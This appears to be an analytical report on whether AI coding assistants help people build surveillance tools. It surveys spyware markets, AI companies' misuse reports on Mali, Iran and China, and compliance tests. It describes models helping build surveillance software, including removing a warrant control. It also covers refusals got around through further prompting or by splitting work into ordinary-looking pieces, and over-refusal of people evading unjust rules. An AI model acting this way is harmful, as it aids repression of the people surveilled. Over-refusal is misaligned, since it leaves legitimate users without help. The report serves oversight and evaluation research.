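The Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort led by Britain and France to curb the misuse of commercial hacking tools, has not removed any products. More than 27 countries have supported the code of practice for states that it produced in April 2025. Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, reports that guidelines for companies followed in November 2026, with American backing. These voluntary guidelines recommend that vendors comply with export controls, assess risks and monitor who can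 use their tools. Campaigners had wanted mandatory kill switches. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Starks that there is no clear way to track how countries are implementing the commitments. A vendor that follows the guidelines will have somewhat higher costs and may turn away some customers, who can then go to a vendor that does not.

American export rules are binding, but they restrict a vendor's supplies more than its sales. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reports that the US put two Israeli vendors on its Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to export to a listed company, and officials start from a "presumption of denial". This can make the vendor's equipment and software more expensive or harder to get. NSO was still on the list in June 2026, according to The Straits Times'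 *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

The list did not stop American investment. Graham and colleagues found that the number of US investors in their sample rose from 11 to 31 in 2024, more than in any other country. In early 2025 the American firm Integrity Partners invested in Candiru, the other vendor listed in 2021.

Financial sanctions go further by barring Americans from doing business with the people and companies named. The US Treasury sanctioned Intellexa and several people connected with it in 2024, then lifted the sanctions on three individuals in December 2025. *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web*, by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, describes continuing Predator activity and entities in Kazakhstan and the Philippines that appear to have imported Intellexa's products. The sanctions may have made Predator more expensive to supply, but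 some customers kept using it.

WhatsApp's lawsuit could hurt NSO's product more than its finances. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that the judge found the punitive damages excessive. The reduced award of $4 million is less than the $7 million that NSO charged for one standard contract. The judge also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp and its users, which removed one of its ways into phones. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes NSO's warning that such an order could "force NSO out of business".

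NSO has appealed, and the order has been hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, asked the court to hold NSO in contempt over new attempts to trick users into opening malicious links. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the judge refused in October. WhatsApp had withheld details of how it traced 23 accounts to NSO because it feared showing spyware companies how it detects them, and the judge found the remaining evidence insufficient. An injunction therefore restricts access only to the extent that the platform can prove a breach without revealing its detection methods.

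American regulators have restricted what data brokers may sell. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered X-Mode, a location data broker, to stop selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics. It later took similar action against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. A federal law passed in 2024 bars brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, or to companies those countries control. Since August 2026, brokers have had to process deletion requests that Californians make through a single state website. These measures leave gaps in the data and exclude some foreign buyers, but an American buyer can still find location data on most other people and places.

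The FTC has acted against individual sellers of stalking apps. In 2021 it banned the maker of SpyFone and its chief executive from the surveillance business, and in December 2025 it refused the executive's request to lift the ban. Customers of a banned app have the inconvenience of finding another, but switching probably doesn't cost them much while similar apps remain on sale. If regulators removed most of these apps, jealous partners could do less without an assistant, and researchers would have to measure that baseline again.

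### Would assistants bring in new sellers?

Coding assistants might make surveillance cheaper by letting small vendors into the market and helping governments build their own tools. Roberts and colleagues say that many states buy hacking tools partly because they have too few specialists of their own. Much of the software these states need is also fairly ordinary. Fabio Pietrosanti, who heads an Italian digital rights centre, told The Record that spyware vendors in Italy sell investigators whole suites that include voice interception, location logs and translation, with spyware as one module. A small team with coding agents could write much of a suite like this. The lone consultant behind Mali's interception system is one example.

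Small companies in Italy also sell spyware without the expensive exploits that Pegasus relies on. EDRi counts dozens of surveillance firms there and says that Italian prosecutors authorised about 5,200 spyware operations in 2024. According to Pietrosanti, profits shrank and many companies exported more when the government capped prices. If assistants cut development costs, more companies could survive at those prices.

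But the Italian market developed before coding agents existed. RCS has been in business since 1992, and the €150 rate dates from 2022. If so many small firms could already write the software, writing it can't have been much of a barrier. Their product depends on a prosecutor who wants the interception, a judge who authorises it and a phone company that cooperates, so a newcomer with an equally good app but no such customer would have little to sell.

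At the top of the market, exploits have been the scarce good. The people Roberts and colleagues interviewed said that these products usually need a chain of exploits. Successful brokers find them through regular contact with governments and researchers, and reputation matters a great deal in this market. Buyers also compete for the same few flaws in popular phones. NSO's warning about the injunction fits this account, since the company would have kept its programmers and code but lost a way into phones. Intellexa's price list is also consistent with it. An agency that already had the software would still pay €9,000 for each extra infection, perhaps because every use risks exposing an exploit. However, a vendor with few competitors could charge the same for ordinary commercial reasons.

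Graham and colleagues added 130 entities to their data, of which only four were vendors, compared with 34 investors and 18 partners, a category that includes resellers. That doesn't look like a rush of new developers, but the data could have missed one because it stops in 2024, before agents could take on long projects, and because small companies are easy to miss. Pietrosanti says that Italy has many more vendors than the six in the Atlantic Council's earlier count.

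The evidence about exploits is also becoming outdated. Recorded Future (2026) judged that most of the AI use it observed in malware in 2025 was at an early stage, and Roberts and colleagues conducted their interviews late that year. Models have improved a lot since then. If they make working exploits cheap to find, small vendors could compete with NSO on technology, and their remaining barriers would be data, customers and legal permission.

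For now, assistants are most likely to bring in new builders where the buyer already has the data. A police force with its own cameras or an employer with its own message archive doesn't need an exploit or a broker, so software may be the main thing it lacks. The case that assistants will bring in new spyware vendors is weaker. It would be stronger if, after coding agents came into common use, Italian prices fell or many more first-time vendors appeared without a change in the law or in phone companies' cooperation.

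### The cheapest existing routes

The table lists low-cost routes with known or typical prices, some of which are several years old. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above, since no trial has measured these differences.

| Tool | Cheapest existing route | Price | Skill needed | What building one's own would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a partner | Phone-finding feature, tracking tag or stalking app | Free to tens of dollars a month | Very little, but often access to the phone | Almost nothing |
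| Naming a stranger from a photograph | Face search subscription | About $30 a month (2022) | Using a website | Little for one person; more speed for many, if the service allows it |
| Recognising known faces on one's own cameras | Free library, or a home camera with face alerts | Free, or roughly $10 a month | Basic programming for the library; none for the camera | Freedom to use any camera and any list of faces |
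| Scoring opinions in posts | Free classifier or chatbot | Free for small amounts of text | Basic programming for large amounts | Custom categories and scores for named accounts, but not access to posts |
| Profiling many people's movements | Police subscription to brokers' data | From $7,500 a year (2022) | Using a search tool | Analysis of positions already held, but no new positions |
| Reading a phone after tricking its owner | Italian police rental | €150 a day or less | Little, but needs legal authority and a phone company's help | Little without that help |
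| Reading a phone without any action by its owner | Government contract for Pegasus | $7 million for 15 phones at a time (2018–2020) | Little, since the vendor does most of the work | Secrecy from the vendor, if the builder can get exploits |

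## Reading AI companies' reports of misuse

AI companies catch some of the people who use their products for surveillance. Anthropic and OpenAI ban these users' accounts and sometimes publish what they did. These reports are the best field evidence so far, because they describe real operators, many of whom appear to work for governments. They don't measure uplift, though, because the companies can't see what the same people could have done without AI.

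### Building, analysing and paperwork

The reports mix three uses of a model: writing or repairing surveillance software, reading posts to judge who is hostile, and writing documents about an operation, such as sales pitches or progress reports. Only the first bears directly on whether coding assistants help novices build surveillance tools. In the second, the model replaces a human reader or translator. In the third, even a good sales pitch doesn't prove that the tool exists.

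Coding agents make these categories harder to separate, since an agent can write a scoring program and then run it in the same session. Considering what the operator would still have if the company closed the account can help distinguish them. An operator who used the assistant to build software would keep the software, while one who used the model as an analyst would keep the finished reports but need another model, or a person, to produce more.

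### The Malian platform

The clearest case of someone building a surveillance tool is Lakana 360, a platform for Mali's intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. According to Anthropic, a lone consultant built it, who was probably independent and based in Bamako. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice traffic. It can also recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match individuals against the national biometric registry. Anthropic doesn't report how well these functions work.

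Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and the control is now off by default. Anthropic mentions no refusal at any stage of the project.

Anthropic is inconsistent about who writes the dossiers. It says in one place that the consultant directed Claude to generate them, and in another that Claude designed the software and did not analyse the dossiers. The second version fits the rest of the account better, because the finished platform runs on the customer's own machines with a local language model.

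This design also allowed the platform to survive the ban. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, which ended Claude's help with the engineering, but it acknowledges that this did not affect the deployed product. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that some actors had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards or bans created too much friction. The Malian platform didn't need a replacement model because the finished product did not run on Claude. Its owner may still need help repairing it, but another assistant could probably provide that.

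The surveillance operators in Anthropic's report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Axios points out that none of them used the company's most powerful models. Open-weight models may therefore soon offer comparable help with building surveillance tools, if they don't already, and no provider could ban the people using them.

Anthropic lists another one-person project among its hacking cases, so a reader who looked only at the surveillance chapter would miss it. A French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to build a search engine for leaked personal data and loaded it with tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers. The hacktivist then published it on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. Some of the data came from the hacktivist's own break-ins, which Claude also helped with. Anthropic calls this one of its clearest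 cases of AI-assisted engineering "applied directly to a mass attack on privacy".

### The Iranian units

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it links, with high confidence, to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies. The units shared no code or staff, but both built software for Arman, a central case-management system. Each file in Arman lists a person's national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab for "action".

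A provincial unit in Qom used Claude for its engineering work. Its main product was a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times utility but collected the identities of social media users in bulk. The unit also built tools that linked phone numbers and messaging accounts to real people. It deployed the extension, and other operators used its tools to monitor and profile Iranians.

The second unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. The organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Its operators used Claude to build a web interface for Arman from the system's existing source code. They also ran a network analysis of 155,216 tweets that picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

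Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not refuse many of the surveillance software tooling requests". These requests probably succeeded because they looked like ordinary development. Refusing to profile someone prevents only one profile, so the software may have been more useful to the units, since a working extension can collect identities for as long as it runs.

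Even Claude's refusals were incomplete. The operators gave it a large volume of posts and asked it to assess what they regarded as opposition sentiment, and the network analysis still produced a list of accounts to watch. Anthropic doesn't report how many requests of each type Claude received, so we can't calculate a compliance rate from this case, as we can from tests with a fixed set of requests.

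Anthropic does give a partial count for a separate Iranian case, in which an actor built malware to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the actor's direct, openly malicious requests, but refused less consistently when the work arrived in small pieces that looked like ordinary web development. A third Iranian account used Claude to design parts of a platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. Anthropic doesn't report the platform's scale or whether anyone used it.

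### When the model is the analyst

In the case of the commercial profiling platform for Iran and the Persian Gulf, most of the activity Anthropic describes is analysis rather than building. Anthropic believes the account belonged to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone working for it. The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time, and Claude sorted their authors into six demographic groups, such as clerical, military and youth, with confidence ratings. Claude also wrote posts for invented personas, and the operator was preparing more than 255 fake accounts.

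Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, during the pilot, and found no evidence that the vendor had used the later stages on real targets. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T brochure, found in leaked Colombian military files, that advertised similar capabilities. The brochure gives Anthropic's report some outside support, but it is marketing material and doesn't show that the product worked. It also suggests a high baseline, because if S2T was already offering this kind of surveillance in early 2023, Claude may have replaced parts of an older product.

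The Chinese scoring systems also used Claude mainly as an analyst. One operator, whom Anthropic judges with medium confidence to be a government contractor, ran an automated system that took in 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. Claude scored each article for political sensitivity, rewrote it in approved terminology and produced a briefing for officials. One clerk could read thirty articles in a morning, so the operator probably saved some labour without gaining a new ability. Anthropic likewise found nothing novel in the capabilities and thought the case notable for how deeply the model had become part of the bureaucracy.

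A municipal cyber police unit built more. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with custom add-ons to extract web pages, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. It also tested a monitoring dashboard. The unit already had access to the database, and an outsider would have found that access much harder to get than the software.

Claude's refusals were uneven in two related cases. In one, it at first refused to help a user linked to a police academy with a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to be intercepted, coercively questioned or closely monitored. In the other, a local state security bureau used Claude over many sessions to get daily briefings on dissidents overseas, and wrote a manual so that colleagues could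 do the same. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards did not intervene in those sessions.

An operation against Uyghurs in Syria had the largest gap between the operator's skill and what the task required. The operator collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups with separate software, then used Claude to find people who might be open to recruitment because of money problems or separation from their families. The operator knew no Arabic, but with Claude's help conversed with targets in the Syrian dialect for several days. Claude declined some of the most severe requests, including one for covert interrogation. The case is evidence that a model can supply a missing skill, but that skill was a language rather than programming, and without Claude the operator would have needed an interpreter.

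Klein's best-known remarks are mostly about this kind of work. He told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target, and that individual employees can now automate work that used to take teams of analysts. A novice who wants to build a face search tool isn't replacing a team of analysts, so these remarks are weak evidence of how much AI would help that novice.

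### Proposals, pitches and progress reports

OpenAI's surveillance cases involve much less building. *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) covers accounts, probably in China, that pitched and debugged a social media monitoring tool. According to the pitches, the tool would find calls for demonstrations and pass the results to Chinese authorities. Only the debugging, which one account did, counts as building. The code mostly called an open-weight model from Meta, and OpenAI found no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had deployed the code.

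The account's user also debugged code for analysing malware, so they were probably not a complete beginner. But the report doesn't establish who wrote the original program or how much of the repair the user could have done alone.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reported that users typically asked ChatGPT for designs or promotional material for monitoring tools and did not ask it to do the monitoring. Besides the user with a supposed government client, it describes one who wanted a proposal for a travel warning system that would compare transport bookings with police records to flag journeys by people classed as high-risk and "Uyghur-related". The user asked only for the proposal, and OpenAI could not confirm that the system existed. Building it would have required bookings and police files that only a state is likely to hold.

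The 2026 cases are similar. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked for help polishing a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other reports from this user described monitoring and profiling with open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, run on local machines. OpenAI could not confirm this either. If the reports were accurate, the user carried out the surveillance with other models and used ChatGPT to edit reports about it.

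Another group asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would collect posts by "key persons", store them and send risk alerts. According to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes two influence operations.

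Design help can still matter, since a good plan tells a beginner which parts to look for, but it is weak evidence of uplift when nobody knows whether it led to a product. OpenAI's cases could also differ from Anthropic's for reasons that have little to do with the users. Most of OpenAI's cases date from 2025, when agents were less capable, and some of its users mentioned other models, which could have done the programming where OpenAI could not see it.

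### Grading a case

A reader who wants to use one of these cases as evidence about uplift can start by setting aside everything the model did as an analyst or a clerk. Four questions remain about the building:

1. **Prior skill.** Could the builder already program? Employment history, earlier code and the questions asked in the first sessions are all evidence. The fact that one person did the work is not, because that person might be an expert.
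2. **Alternative route.** What would the builder have bought, downloaded or hired without the assistant, and at what price?
3. **Working product.** Did the tool run on real data, and how often was it right? A proposal counts for less than a prototype, and a prototype for less than a tool in regular use.
4. **Verification.** Has anyone other than the operator and the AI company examined the tool or its results?

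Each answer can be strong, weak or unknown. Averaging them would be a mistake, because a claim that an assistant enabled a novice to build a working tool depends on all four. If the builder's skill is unknown, even excellent evidence that the tool works can't support that claim. It can still support a more modest claim, for example that the assistant contributed to a tool that people use.

The table applies the questions to the Malian platform and to the main product of each Iranian unit.

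| Question | Lakana 360, Mali | Browser extension, Iran | Interface for Arman, Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior skill | Unknown, but probably a professional | Unknown | Unknown, but the system's back end already existed |
| Alternative route | A commercial interception system or a team of programmers, at unknown cost | A hired or in-house web developer, probably | The programmers who built the back end, if still available |
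| Working product | Deployed, with unknown accuracy | In use, with unknown reach and error rate | Built, with no performance figures |
| Verification | Anthropic only | Anthropic only | Anthropic only |

For Mali, the most important unknown is what alternative the intelligence service had to using the assistant. If it could have bought a similar system from a foreign vendor, the assistant may have saved it money or let it carry out the project without involving a vendor. None of the prices needed to calculate the savings is public. If no vendor would sell, the assistant may have given the service a capability it would otherwise have lacked for years.

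The case is also less well verified than the press coverage suggests. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, calls the builder a "tech consultant" and repeats the main facts without an independent check. Anthropic cites the US State Department and Human Rights Watch, but only as evidence that Malian security services have detained and abducted journalists and opposition figures. That record makes the danger credible but doesn't confirm anything about the platform.

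The Malian case would be evidence about novices if a journalist or a court established that the consultant had little programming experience. For the Iranian extension, it would be most useful to know whether the Qom unit had tried and failed to build something similar before it had Claude.

The hacktivist's search engine may be easier to verify because outsiders could visit it, but prior skill is again a problem. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into serious attackers. However, this hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress with Claude's help, and Anthropic doesn't explain how much of that the person could have done alone.

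Public traces are easier to find for influence operations than for surveillance tools. When the Chinese law enforcement user's progress report mentioned an unusual hashtag, OpenAI searched for it and found it on several platforms. A database of intercepted calls leaves no such trace, so outside confirmation usually has to come from a leak, a former employee or someone the system was used against.

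### Which cases become public

A case reaches the public only if the company detects it and then decides to publish it. Anthropic is open about the second step, explaining that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it found. The combined effect can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices and 20 professional contractors build surveillance tools with an assistant. The company detects 1% of the novices and half of the contractors, which gives ten of each. It then publishes one in ten of the novice cases and eight in ten of the contractor cases:

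| Group | Builders | Detected | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Contractors | 20 | 10 | 8 |

Readers would see eight contractors and one novice, although 98% of the builders were novices. The same cases could be published if hardly any of the builders were novices. A count of reported cases can't show which is true, and it leaves out everyone who tried and failed.

Some operators are easier to detect than others for reasons unrelated to skill. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so users there often connect through VPNs, which may help investigators notice them. A jealous partner who asks for a location-tracking script from an ordinary home connection gives investigators far fewer clues. AI companies cannot see what a state does with open-weight models on its own machines. OpenAI noticed the Chinese law enforcement user only because that person also used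 ChatGPT for office work.

The companies also have a stake in what they report. A case in which one consultant using Claude replaces an engineering team is both a warning about the product and an advertisement for it. OpenAI presents its findings as part of a case for "democratic AI", and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) concerns campaigns against American data centres and OpenAI itself. But a company may hesitate to publish failures that embarrass it or expose it to legal claims, so admissions against its own interest deserve more weight than flattering claims. Anthropic's concession about the Iranian software requests is such an admission, while its description of Claude as the Malian platform's "primary engineering workforce" is closer to a flattering claim.

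Academic reviews of these reports can't remove these biases. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and concluded that attackers mostly use language models to speed up existing work and rarely use them for novel attacks. This conclusion agrees with Klein's remarks, but both are based largely on what the companies chose to investigate and publish.

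Few of the people in these reports are clearly novices. Investigators mainly want to know whom an operator works for, so they describe locations, working hours and clients more often than programming experience. Most of these operators belong to organisations that could employ programmers. Coding agents also make skill harder to judge, because an expert and a beginner can give an agent the same one-line instruction.

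The clearest signs of low skill come from two OpenAI cases, neither of which involved building a surveillance tool. In OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025), users posing as journalists and consultants asked questions about hacking tools that were so basic that the company inferred they had little expertise. ChatGPT gave only general explanations. In a case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user who claimed to be a novice programmer wanted simple instructions for installing face-swapping software. ChatGPT's answer drew on the software's public documentation, which the user could have read directly, and OpenAI doesn't report whether the installation worked.

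AI companies could partly determine how skilled these users were from records they already hold. A user's first sessions often show whether they can read an error message or spot a wrong answer. The logs may also show how many requests the model refused, how long the project took and whether the finished program ran. If companies published these details for each case, outsiders could judge the builders' skill much more reliably, but they would still have to estimate what the same people could have done without an assistant.

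## Testing which surveillance requests assistants carry out

Researchers can measure how often a model helps with surveillance requests by writing the requests themselves and counting the answers that give real help. Misuse reports rarely show this rate.

Researchers usually first sort the requests into categories, such as face recognition or location tracking. They send each request to the model in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. People, other models or both then label the answers, and the researchers report a compliance rate for each category. Labelling is the hard part, because a model can refuse but still describe most of what the user wanted, or agree but supply something useless.

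### ChatGPT and 110 surveillance requests

Hussain and Nicholas Vincent wrote 110 prompts in seven categories, based on earlier research and reports of real surveillance systems. They tested ChatGPT between March and May 2026 through its public website, logged out and using whichever model a first-time visitor would get. Half the prompts were plain requests for a short answer or for code, and ChatGPT gave substantive help for 33 of these 55 (60%). The other 55 used known methods of getting around refusals, and ChatGPT helped with 40.

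The table pools both halves. Its last column comes from HarmBench, an automatic classifier that labels whether an answer clearly fulfills the request.

| Category | Prompts | Substantive help, human label | Harmful, HarmBench label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined systems | 12 | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Infrastructure, such as camera networks | 15 | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 17 | 70.6% | 58.8% |
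| Inferring private traits | 16 | 68.8% | 56.2% |
| Code for surveillance tools | 17 | 64.7% | 56.2% |
| Automated monitoring workflows | 15 | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All | 110 | 66.4% | 61.5% |

The code category is the most relevant to novices who want to build something. It included tools for matching faces in a folder of photographs and for linking phone numbers to names. The 64.7% is 11 of 17 requests. Nine of the 17 were plain and eight were adversarial, so it isn't the rate an ordinary user would see. Even if the 17 were a random sample of such requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 83%.

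Disinformation has little to do with building surveillance tools, and ChatGPT helped with only four of the 11 plain requests in that category. Excluding those 11 requests raises its compliance rate on plain requests to 29 of 44, or 66%.

One person labelled all the answers. As a check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 also labelled them, each under two sets of instructions. Under the explicit instructions, the models had to count any operational help, even after a stated refusal. The open instructions didn't specify how to label that case. Claude agreed with the human on 95.5% of answers under the explicit instructions and 93.6% under the open ones. GPT-5 agreed on 92.7% and 84.5%, respectively.

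Raw agreement overstates how well the labellers agree, because two labellers who each say "yes" about two-thirds of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It is about 0.90 for the best of the four comparisons and 0.63 for the worst. The overall compliance rate also depends on the judge. The human counted 73 compliant answers, or 66%, whereas GPT-5 under the open instructions counted 82, which would raise the rate to 75%.

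Some answers have no obviously correct label. In one case, ChatGPT declined to write a tool for secretly forwarding a phone's text messages, but wrote code that recorded incoming messages on the phone itself. The human counted this as help, but HarmBench did not.

Hussain acknowledges several limits. The study covers one product over a few months, and OpenAI's website doesn't show the exact model version. A yes-or-no label doesn't capture how severe or usable the help is. Claude also helped draft the prompts before judging the answers, which could bias its labels. Most importantly, the researchers developed the prompts by trial and error on ChatGPT to show what it could produce. The 60% therefore applies only to these 55 requests and isn't an estimate of the chance that ChatGPT will help with a typical surveillance request.

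### Why ordinary-looking requests raise the rate

Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SocialHarmBench*, found much lower rates with their set of openly harmful requests, 98 of which are about surveillance. Without any adversarial techniques, HarmBench labelled these shares of the surveillance answers as harmful:

| Model | Harmful answers to surveillance requests |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% |
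| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 16% |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% |

The same classifier labelled 57.4% of ChatGPT's answers to Hussain's plain requests as harmful, so the scoring method can't explain much of the gap. The choice of requests probably explains most of it, since Hussain included work that looks like routine engineering. But the studies also used different models, and Pandey and colleagues did not test ChatGPT's public website. Some of their requests ask for an opinion about surveillance or refer to past regimes, so not all of them test whether a model will help build a tool.

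The effect of the mix is simple to calculate. If a share $w$ of the requests look ordinary, the overall compliance rate is

$$C = w\,c_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-w)\,c_{\text{open}}$$

where $c_{\text{ordinary}}$ and $c_{\text{open}}$ are the rates for ordinary-looking and openly abusive requests. Take an invented model that helps with 90% of the former and 10% of the latter. Its overall rate is 10% if every request is openly abusive, 50% if half are, and 74% if only a fifth are. Its behaviour is the same each time, so a single rate means little unless the researchers also report the mix.

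Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models in March 2026, varying how openly each request revealed its purpose. Its 138 scenarios covered many kinds of authoritarian projects, including mass surveillance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. But when the task was a routine change to existing code, all five models complied almost every time, even though the code was plainly written for repression. This matches Anthropic's admission about the tooling requests from the Iranian units.

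The result is especially relevant to coding agents, which usually work inside an existing project and can read its files. It is somewhat tentative because models scored the answers and Hall had not yet checked those scores against human ones. A small repair to an existing system also helps the user less than building the system would.

### Refusal figures in system cards

AI companies publish their own safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported a test of Claude Code with 61 prohibited and 61 permitted requests, each run ten times. The prohibited requests included ones for malware, attacks that overload websites, and software to monitor people without their consent. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the prohibited requests and completed 98.4% of the permitted ones. Another Anthropic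 model, Opus 5, refused 83.6% and completed 99.7%.

A second test gave the models control of a computer and 112 harmful tasks. Surveillance and unauthorised data collection was one of its three risk areas. The order of the two models reversed, with Opus 5 refusing 93.75% of the tasks and Mythos 5.1 refusing 85.71%. Neither test has a separate figure for surveillance, so a model could carry out many of the surveillance requests and still have a high overall refusal rate.

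Anthropic has a separate test for tracking and surveillance, in which another model plays a user who pursues a harmful goal over a whole conversation. Mythos 5.1 did worse on it than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when tested without the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its consumer website. Anthropic had substantially revised the test in June, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, so scores from before and after aren't comparable. Each risk area also has its own grading rules, so a surveillance score can't be compared with one for, say, election interference.

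The June card also describes Sonnet 5 building a system of categories for profiling people, then declining to sort social media posts into them. A grader who marks the whole conversation as a refusal would miss that the user still has the categories and could apply them with another tool.

These tests leave out some of the protections that Anthropic uses in its live products, which may therefore stop more requests. Hussain tested a live product with whatever filters OpenAI was running. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

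### A matched-purpose test for coding agents

In a better test, researchers would request the same component several times and change only the stated purpose. In the lawful version of the earlier example, a delivery firm wants a script that finds where its own vans park overnight, and the drivers know about it. In the abusive version, someone wants the script to follow a former partner in secret. The unclear version gives no purpose. Because the technical specification stays the same, the test can show whether the agent responds to the purpose or just to the technology. Researchers would repeat this for many components, including face matching and opinion scoring.

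The table shows invented compliance rates for three agents.

| Agent | Lawful purpose | Unclear purpose | Abusive purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| B | 97% | 90% | 5% |
| C | 45% | 20% | 2% |

A test with only abusive requests would rank C slightly above B, although C refuses to help more than half of the people with a legitimate need. B distinguishes well between stated purposes, but it helps nine in ten people who don't give one. Abusers have little reason to reveal their plans, so the unclear column may best show how the assistants would respond to them.

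Asking about the purpose of an unclear request may be better than refusing it. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Sonnet 5 was more likely than its predecessor to ask what the finished product was for before starting work. Researchers should label such questions separately and prepare a standard reply for each version of the request, so they can see what the agent does next. They should also put the purpose in the project's files in some runs, given what Hall found.

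Like this design, Anthropic's Claude Code test includes permitted requests and runs each request ten times. But its permitted requests are for security work, such as checking a website for weaknesses. They aren't lawful versions of the prohibited ones, so the test can't show whether Claude responds differently to requests for monitoring with consent and requests for monitoring without it.

Repeated runs matter because a model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse about 10% of the prohibited runs. It could have accepted about six of the 61 requests every time, so that retrying would not help a user, or accepted each request about one time in ten, so that a user who tried ten times would have roughly a 64% chance of getting help. Researchers should therefore report both the average acceptance rate and the number of requests accepted at least once.

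**Running the code** shows whether the agent wrote a working program. Hussain labelled answers by reading them, which can't reliably show this. Researchers can instead have the agent work on an isolated computer with harmless data for which they know the correct output, such as invented vehicle positions. They can then record separately whether the agent agreed, whether the program ran and whether its output was right. They should also check the files left after a refusal, because an agent may write most of a program before it declines to continue.

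**Refusals of lawful requests** could be a problem for surveillance even if the average refusal rate across topics is low, because lawful and abusive surveillance requests can be technically identical. On the consumer website, for example, Fable 5.1 refused only 0.34% of the harmless requests in Anthropic's September test, but that test covered 16 policy areas.

People trying to avoid surveillance also need help, for example to find a stalking app on their own phone. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. The newsletter Philosophy of Computing's article *Blind Refusal* (2026) compares this finding with Hall's and notes that models tend to carry out authoritarian instructions but are reluctant to help people evade them.

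Refusals can also depend on who the user wants to criticise. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested requests for political flyers and poems. Models refused 14% of requests about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of requests about restrictive ones. A surveillance test limited to one country could miss a similar difference.

### Why compliance is not uplift

A simple formula relates compliance to uplift. Suppose an assistant helps a share $q$ of the novices who ask. With help, their chance of ending up with a working tool is $s_1$, and without help it is $s_0$. If the novices it refuses do as well as they would have done with no assistant, then

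$$U = q\,(s_1 - s_0)$$

These invented figures show how far compliance and uplift can diverge:

| Task | Compliance ($q$) | Success without help ($s_0$) | Success with help ($s_1$) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming one stranger from a photograph | 90% | 95% | 97% | 1.8 points |
| Building a city-wide camera network | 90% | 0% | 1% | 0.9 points |
| Matching faces on one's own cameras | 40% | 20% | 80% | 24 points |

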